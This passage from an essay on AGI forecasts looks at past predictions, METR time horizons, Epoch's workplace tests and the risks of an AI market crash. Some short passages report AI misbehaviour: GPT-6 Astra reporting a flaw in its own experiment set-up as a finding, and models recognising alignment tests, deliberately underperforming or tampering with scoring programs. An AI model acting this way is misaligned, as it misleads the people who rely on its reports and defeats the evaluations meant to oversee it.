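The figure for computing power is so high partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a later starting date, roughly 2000, when enough computing power to run a human brain first became affordable. If Moravec was right that the early programs ran on computers far too weak for the job, the failures of the 1960s and 1970s tell us almost nothing about how hard AGI is. Starting the count in 2000 leaves 26 failed years, and the change matters most to people who thought AGI fairly easy. It raises the ten-year figure from 7.8 to 12 per cent with *f* = 1/50, but only from 2.6 to 3 per cent with *f* = 1/300.

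Davidson combined the versions, allowed a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent. His framework leaves out evidence about how capable AI systems are. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems fell far short of AGI. In December 2026, AI agents complete research tasks at OpenAI without help, so leaving out that evidence now probably makes the figures too low.

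### Biological Anchors

Biological Anchors, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020, gave a median date of about 2050 for AI transforming the world. It was one of the most influential forecasts of the early 2020s, and that date now looks too late.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological quantities as guides. One was the computation in a human brain as a child grows up. The largest was the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, about 10^41 operations. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23.

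2. Forecast how much computation a developer could buy each year, from falling prices and rising budgets.

3. Forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

4. Find the year when the supply meets the need.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, compares these inputs with what happened. Cotra was close on prices and budgets but badly wrong on algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Overall, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

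Small differences in a growth rate add up to a large difference in the date. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, growth of 3.6-fold a year takes about 22 years to supply it, and growth of 10.7-fold takes about 12. Counting from 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. (Cotra's own model was more complicated, and she expected the requirement to be uncertain by many orders of magnitude.)

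Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of how much computation it took to match a 2012 image-recognition program. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on that task, but many remained for the most advanced models. She then lowered the figure further to be cautious. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and a critic who blogged as Nostalgebraist had pointed out how little evidence supported it.

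In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's later model, and its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. This corrected the growth rates but not the estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which nobody has measured. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is not a neutral judge because he also co-wrote a well-known forecast of very early AGI, but the error in the growth rate is well documented. A reader who had moved Cotra's date from 2050 to 2070 in 2020, believing that AI forecasts are always too early, would have added to her error.

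### Surveys of researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers much the same question several times since 2016. They ask when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Median answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

If AGI were always the same distance away, the last column would stay constant. It fell by 21 years in seven.

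However, most of the fall happened between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also recruited from six research venues instead of two and had about four times as many participants, so some of the change may reflect who answered. A reader of *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether the logo of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, had influenced who took part, and a reply acknowledged that there were no data on this. The wording of the question matters even more than the sample, since the 2023 survey's median for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than its median for high-level machine intelligence.

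The survey medians are therefore poor guides for predicting an exact year, but they are good evidence against the claim that researchers always predict AGI is twenty years away. The median forecast started far beyond twenty years and got shorter as AI systems improved.

### Forecasts that came due

Nobody can score an AGI forecast yet, but people have made many shorter-term forecasts about AI whose dates have passed. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked 69 questions from a contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Overall, the forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests and overestimated the growth of supercomputers and of the number of research papers. Most of the questions closed before or shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

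Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
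| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters mostly came from the circle that the "always twenty years away" argument criticises, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. If that circle habitually exaggerated progress, its forecasts for 2025 should have been too high. They were about right or too low on all but one of the tests, and far too low on revenue, even allowing for an outdated starting figure. The forecasters did overestimate how much the public would care.

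Forecasters' accuracy on the 2025 questions doesn't confirm the dates they predict for AGI. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as people who expected them earlier, and perhaps slightly better. Those who expected them earlier tended to forecast higher test scores. But Epoch AI points out that people can also expect AGI late because they doubt that test scores are a good measure of progress towards it, and accurate forecasts of the scores can't settle whether they are.

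Cotra finished third of the 421. In January 2026 she published new forecasts for the year. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

Results like these have changed some sceptics' minds. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls dismissing worries about advanced AI as a journalist in 2015, partly because so few mainstream institutions shared them. He now works for the organisation that employed Cotra and Davidson. He argues that forecasters who took AI seriously early have earned more trust, and he is right that they foresaw its importance better than most institutions did. But judging a group by its successful members is also a selection effect, in the opposite direction. The same circle included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 expected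 smarter-than-human AI around 2008.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent forecast from this circle, came out in April 2025. Written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, including Alexander, it tells a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes vastly more capable than people by the end of the year. The five thought 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, one of the five, had a median of about 2031 when he was publicly debating the subject.

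In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2070, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, which traces his and Lifland's forecasts. Over the next seven years his median moved about four decades earlier, so he has not always predicted that AGI was twenty years away.

After *AI 2027* appeared, his dates moved later and then earlier again. At the end of 2025 his median for an "Automated Coder", a system useful enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, was late 2029. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that he had moved it to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again by mid-2026.

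Critics can fairly point out that a date which moves by a year and a half in three months was never very precise. But the date has moved both earlier and later, whereas a forecaster who always postpones AGI would only have moved it later. The group's model also ties the date to a measurement, the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks. If that time horizon grew more slowly, the forecast would move later without anyone having to admit they had changed their mind.

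If no AI surpasses the best programmers in 2027, the scenario will be wrong. That would be much weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, because his median of mid-2028 leaves half of the probability for later dates.

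## Signals of real progress and of hype, then and now

As of December 2026, almost all the signs that made the failed ventures look promising are present again, on a larger scale. This alone isn't evidence against today's AI, because the ventures that survived showed many of the same signs.

### Signals that misled

Founders' confidence has never distinguished real progress from hype. Herbert Simon, Ben Goertzel and Henry Markram were all very confident, but so was Shane Legg, whose forecast has held up much better. In 2026 OpenAI's Greg Brockman called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence", according to The Decoder, and some months later he said that AGI had arrived. The Decoder's article also mentions a growing number of researchers who think language models are a dead end. Some leaders now sound alarmed as well as confident, but a warning that a product is dangerously powerful is not much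 better evidence than a boast, because it also promotes the product.

Builders usually chose demonstrations that flattered their systems. DARPA's vehicle passed its public tests because the engineers used whatever would pass the next one. In early 2026 AI companies and users publicised agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, estimated that such jobs would take people weeks or months, but noted that they come with unusually precise specifications. A compiler, for instance, can be tested on thousands of existing programs. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that later in the year Ethan Mollick, a business professor, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could and then to start a profitable business, and called the model "almost" AGI. Users have less reason than companies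 to hide failures, but a list of impressive results still doesn't show how often the same system fails.

The press paid attention to the robot Shakey in 1970 and to the Fifth Generation in the 1980s, and both times journalists described something grander than the researchers had. In 2026 the press follows a chart from METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The chart plots the length of the tasks these systems can complete. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be waiting for the chart's latest update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the chart was many people's first introduction to the case for taking AI seriously. The chart deserves attention more than a magazine profile does, because readers can examine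 how METR made it, but press attention doesn't make the evidence stronger.

Fear of Japan's spending helped to launch Strategic Computing, but that spending showed only that Japan's government believed in the idea. The rival is now China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Forecasters can now estimate what a rival has built instead of relying on its announcements. But such estimates show only which country is ahead, not whether either can build general AI.

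Money raised was also a poor guide, since Vicarious and Cyc each had $100 million or more. It is a slightly better guide now because the results of spending it are easier to predict. Cyc paid people to write more rules, and nobody could say how much another million rules would help. OpenAI could use scaling laws to estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it.

The last misleading signal is the claim to be nearly finished. Goertzel thought Webmind was three-quarters complete, and Lenat once said the same work was 95 per cent done. The modern equivalent is to extrapolate a trend to a completion date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures in which its model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Unlike Goertzel's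 estimate, this one is based on measurements and will soon be easy to check. But it assumes that the remaining work isn't much harder than the work already done, which may be wrong.

### Signals that separated the survivors

The table scores four ventures that fell short, as well as DeepMind when it published its Atari results and OpenAI when it announced GPT-3. The last row scores the leading language models of late 2026. The entries are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

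| Venture | One method, new tasks | Outsiders' tests | Gains from more compute | Others could reproduce it | Paying users | Dated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver, 1959 | Partly; people rewrote the tables | No | No | Method published | No | Missed |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | No | No | Faster, no broader | Rarely; it needed special machines | No | Speed target roughly met |
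| Cyc, 1995–2023 | Partly; often needed new reasoners | Almost none | No | No | Yes | Missed |
| Webmind, 2001 | No | No | Not measured | No | Few | Missed |
| DeepMind, 2015 | Yes, with a new network for each game | Yes | Not yet measured | Yes, from its code | No | Too early |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Yes, with one model | Yes | Yes | Yes, soon after | Just beginning | Met, for the loss |
| Leading models, late 2026 | Yes, unevenly | Yes | Yes, mainly on checkable tasks | Yes | Yes | Mostly met or beaten |

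Having paying customers is the weakest of the six signals. Cycorp had customers for decades, while DeepMind had almost none when Google bought it. The other five signals separate the groups fairly well, though the comparison can't prove much with only two survivors.

### Time horizons

The most widely quoted outside test is METR's, which measures an AI system's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes successfully 50% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

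1. They collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.

2. They pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks they have to rely on an expert's estimate.

3. They give each AI agent six attempts at every task, and check the attempts for cheating.

4. They fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

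Suppose an agent has a horizon of 27 hours and its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 1 / (1 + *t*/27). It would then complete 90 per cent of 3-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 6.75-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 108-hour tasks. The steepness of this curve is assumed for the example. The 27 hours measure task difficulty. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

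By May 2026, METR considered any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks. On these, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours took 4.75 doublings, or one about every four months. This roughly agrees with METR's figure, even though the tasks have changed.

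Other statisticians and amateurs have looked for flaws in the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake of its own that had inflated recent horizons, which cut them by up to 20 per cent. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

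Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. The paper used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rose between two and thirty minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal progress, and a forecaster who extends the line to tasks of a month or a year has to assume that difficulty won't start rising more steeply.

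The November update also included work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers might use, and had staff score the designs. None was good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. But the update had few tasks without a checkable answer, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that most of the human times for the new long tasks are estimates.

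### The same models at work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Its researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could safely hand the job over. In October the best two models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

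GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful employee would have noticed the mistake in the set-up, and a manager who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

Hong and colleagues warn that 65 per cent does not mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. The same warning applies to Goertzel's team. But Hong and colleagues had written down what a finished job looks like, so they could see when AI met the standard for a task. They dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

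*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of test scores. So averaging many standard tests can hide a 17-point difference in useful work. The sample is one small research organisation, so the results are a better guide to office research than to nursing or plumbing.

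OpenAI has figures from many more tasks. It reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only a quarter of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

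On the curve above, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at about 90 per cent of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI recorded 46 per cent. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, made a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculated that agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google at an 80 per cent success rate. Estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

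Naam's high figures come from converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion adds another source of error. Some of the researchers' tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of them were, no agent could score above 80 per cent at any length. And a researcher who knows a project well may estimate an hour for a job that would take METR's contractors much longer because they are new to it. These points could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not a factor of thirty. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, which are easier to check.

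The gap matters most to forecasts that use METR's trend to date the automation of AI research, as the *AI 2027* group does. If real work lags behind the chart by a constant factor, the date moves later by a fixed amount. A factor of ten would delay it by about a year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the factor keeps growing, as Naam argues it did between June and October, the error from extending METR's line grows every month. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether the factor is constant or growing.

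### Gains with added compute

None of the failed ventures could show that its system became steadily more capable as it ran on larger computers. Language models have improved this way, and the measurements now cover several years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined progress since 2023 on four measures and found strong evidence that it had sped up on three of them. Two trend lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

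The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not been training for those conditions. The three faster measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning can reward a correct one. Developers also changed several things around the same time, including the training method and the amount of computing a model uses to answer, so no one can credit the whole gain to compute. A forecast based on this signal is more reliable for work that a computer can check than for management or politics.

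### Reproduction, and proofs that a machine can check

For decades outsiders could not test Cyc because its owner kept it closed. Today several rival companies reach similar results by similar methods, and METR has published time horizons for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States and from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. One company might fool itself or its customers for a while, but it seems unlikely that seven competitors could all do so on the same outside test.

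Mathematics allows an even stricter form of reproduction. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the company or understand how its AI found the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal version of the problem matches the original.

In autumn 2026, AI made progress on another famous problem besides the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Five outside experts accepted the proof but wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills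 Theory*, 2026).

A third result concerns many-dimensional polyhedra, which are solid shapes with flat faces. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always joins any two corners. In November OpenAI released a disproof that passed checking in Lean, a computer proof checker, as the mathematician Gil Kalai described in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). In December Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, for which the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents.

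EQP, the program that arguably fulfilled Simon's prediction about theorems, was a specialised theorem prover. DeepMind's agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, a general model whose public versions also write letters and summarise meetings. One method now works for both theorems and everyday tasks, as the General Problem Solver was meant to but never did.

The proofs show conclusively that AI can produce new and important mathematics. They are weaker evidence about other work because every attempt at a proof can be checked exactly. An AI system can try a thousand arguments and keep the one that passes, much as a chess program can search for a winning move. METR's researchers had no such check for the test designs they rejected.

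### Predictions that came due

At Cyc and Webmind the predicted dates came and went without consequences. Forecasters in 2026 are easier to hold to account.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) forecast that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The Yang–Mills proof came within a year, so the public forecast for significant discoveries was about two years too late. OpenAI's target of an AI research intern by September 2026 was closer, allowing for the help the intern still needs.

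Cotra's forecasts of the time horizon are more instructive because they missed in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range from about 15 to 40 hours. After a new model scored about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, so the January forecast looks good and the revision looks too high, at least for public models. The comparison is not exact, because the second guess concerned tasks like those in the old set and METR had since added harder ones. Still, Cotra seems to have overcorrected after being surprised by fast progress, whereas old failures encourage forecasters to expect too little progress.

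### Models that recognise tests

A test score is good evidence only if the system treats the test like ordinary work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes an evaluation of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which examines how a model behaves, for instance whether it breaks rules when nobody seems to be watching.

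A model can behave well because it has recognised a test, but it can't prove a theorem that way, so test recognition weakens the evidence about safety more than the evidence about ability. Ability scores can still mislead. A model may deliberately do badly, which would lead forecasters to underestimate it. It may also earn a score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that marks it. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cases, and rescores them. Ventures of the 1980s didn't have to worry about either problem.

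### Claims about unreleased models

Outsiders know least about the companies' strongest models. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR's staff internal test scores and figures on its training, and let them interview employees. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

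Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what is missing, as far as the agreement allowed. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see, and METR's staff were unsure how to interpret much of it.

People have still changed their forecasts because of METR's finding. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 framework left out evidence about current AI systems, now expects AI research to be fully automated much sooner than he did before. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more cautious about what follows, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after AI does all the research. Updating is reasonable, since METR has a good record and no product to sell, but the update should be smaller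 than if anybody could check the finding.

### Use, and the gap between ability and adoption

The expert-system boom showed that people will pay for a method with little future. Customers pay far more for AI in 2026. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth a day at list prices. The heaviest users there use $23,000 worth, according to Udinmwen. But staff at an AI company do not pay for this usage themselves, and they are strongly encouraged to use the product.

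Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, gave the best-known argument for expecting a long delay between AI gaining abilities and people putting them to use. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products built on them, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came nearly forty years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned whole factories around electric motors. Organisations will also need time to change their rules, training and division of labour around AI, especially where mistakes can kill people.

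If they are right, the economic effects would lag, so weak effects in 2026 are poor evidence that AGI is far away, and strong test scores are equally poor evidence that most jobs will soon change. Epoch's results suggest one reason for the delay. A report that meets 82 per cent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest, so an employer may gain little until the score is close to 100, and then suddenly gain a lot.

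The delay may be shorter than it was with electricity, because businesses can reach an AI agent through the computers they already have, and a sufficiently capable agent could do some of the reorganising. AI companies are also the first to use their own models, so slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't stop OpenAI from using AI to build its next model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies better to forecasts of automated labour than to forecasts of when the first AGI will exist. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's new open-ended tests were a welcome change and that he wasn't surprised models did poorly on them.

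### What a market crash would prove

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was increasing risks in the global financial system, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds that year, about 700 times the cost of the Fifth Generation project, before adjusting for inflation. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, so a problem at one firm can spread quickly to the others. The Bank also thought share prices remained "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

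Lenders need AI companies to earn enough, soon enough, to repay them. A company could build a model that matches people at most intellectual work and still go bankrupt if rivals sold something similar for less, or if customers took ten years to reorganise around it. The crash of 2000 helped to close Webmind before anyone had learned whether its engine could think. It also closed many internet companies whose ideas later made money for others.

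A crash can also expose a real weakness in the method. In the late 1980s, cheaper computers ruined the makers of Lisp machines, which didn't show that symbolic AI was flawed. But the cost of maintaining hand-written rules also drove customers away from expert systems, and that was a fault of the method. To judge whether a crash in AI shares reflected such a fault, a forecaster would look at measurements from the months before it. If time horizons and scores on real work had already stopped rising while companies kept adding compute, the method would be the more likely cause.

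Even a purely financial crash would delay AGI. If a crash froze spending on computers and left only the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power would take a little over six years instead of three. It would probably take even longer, because researchers need computers to test new algorithms. But the trained models, the published methods and most of the chips would remain, and whoever bought the bankrupt companies' models and chips could continue the work.
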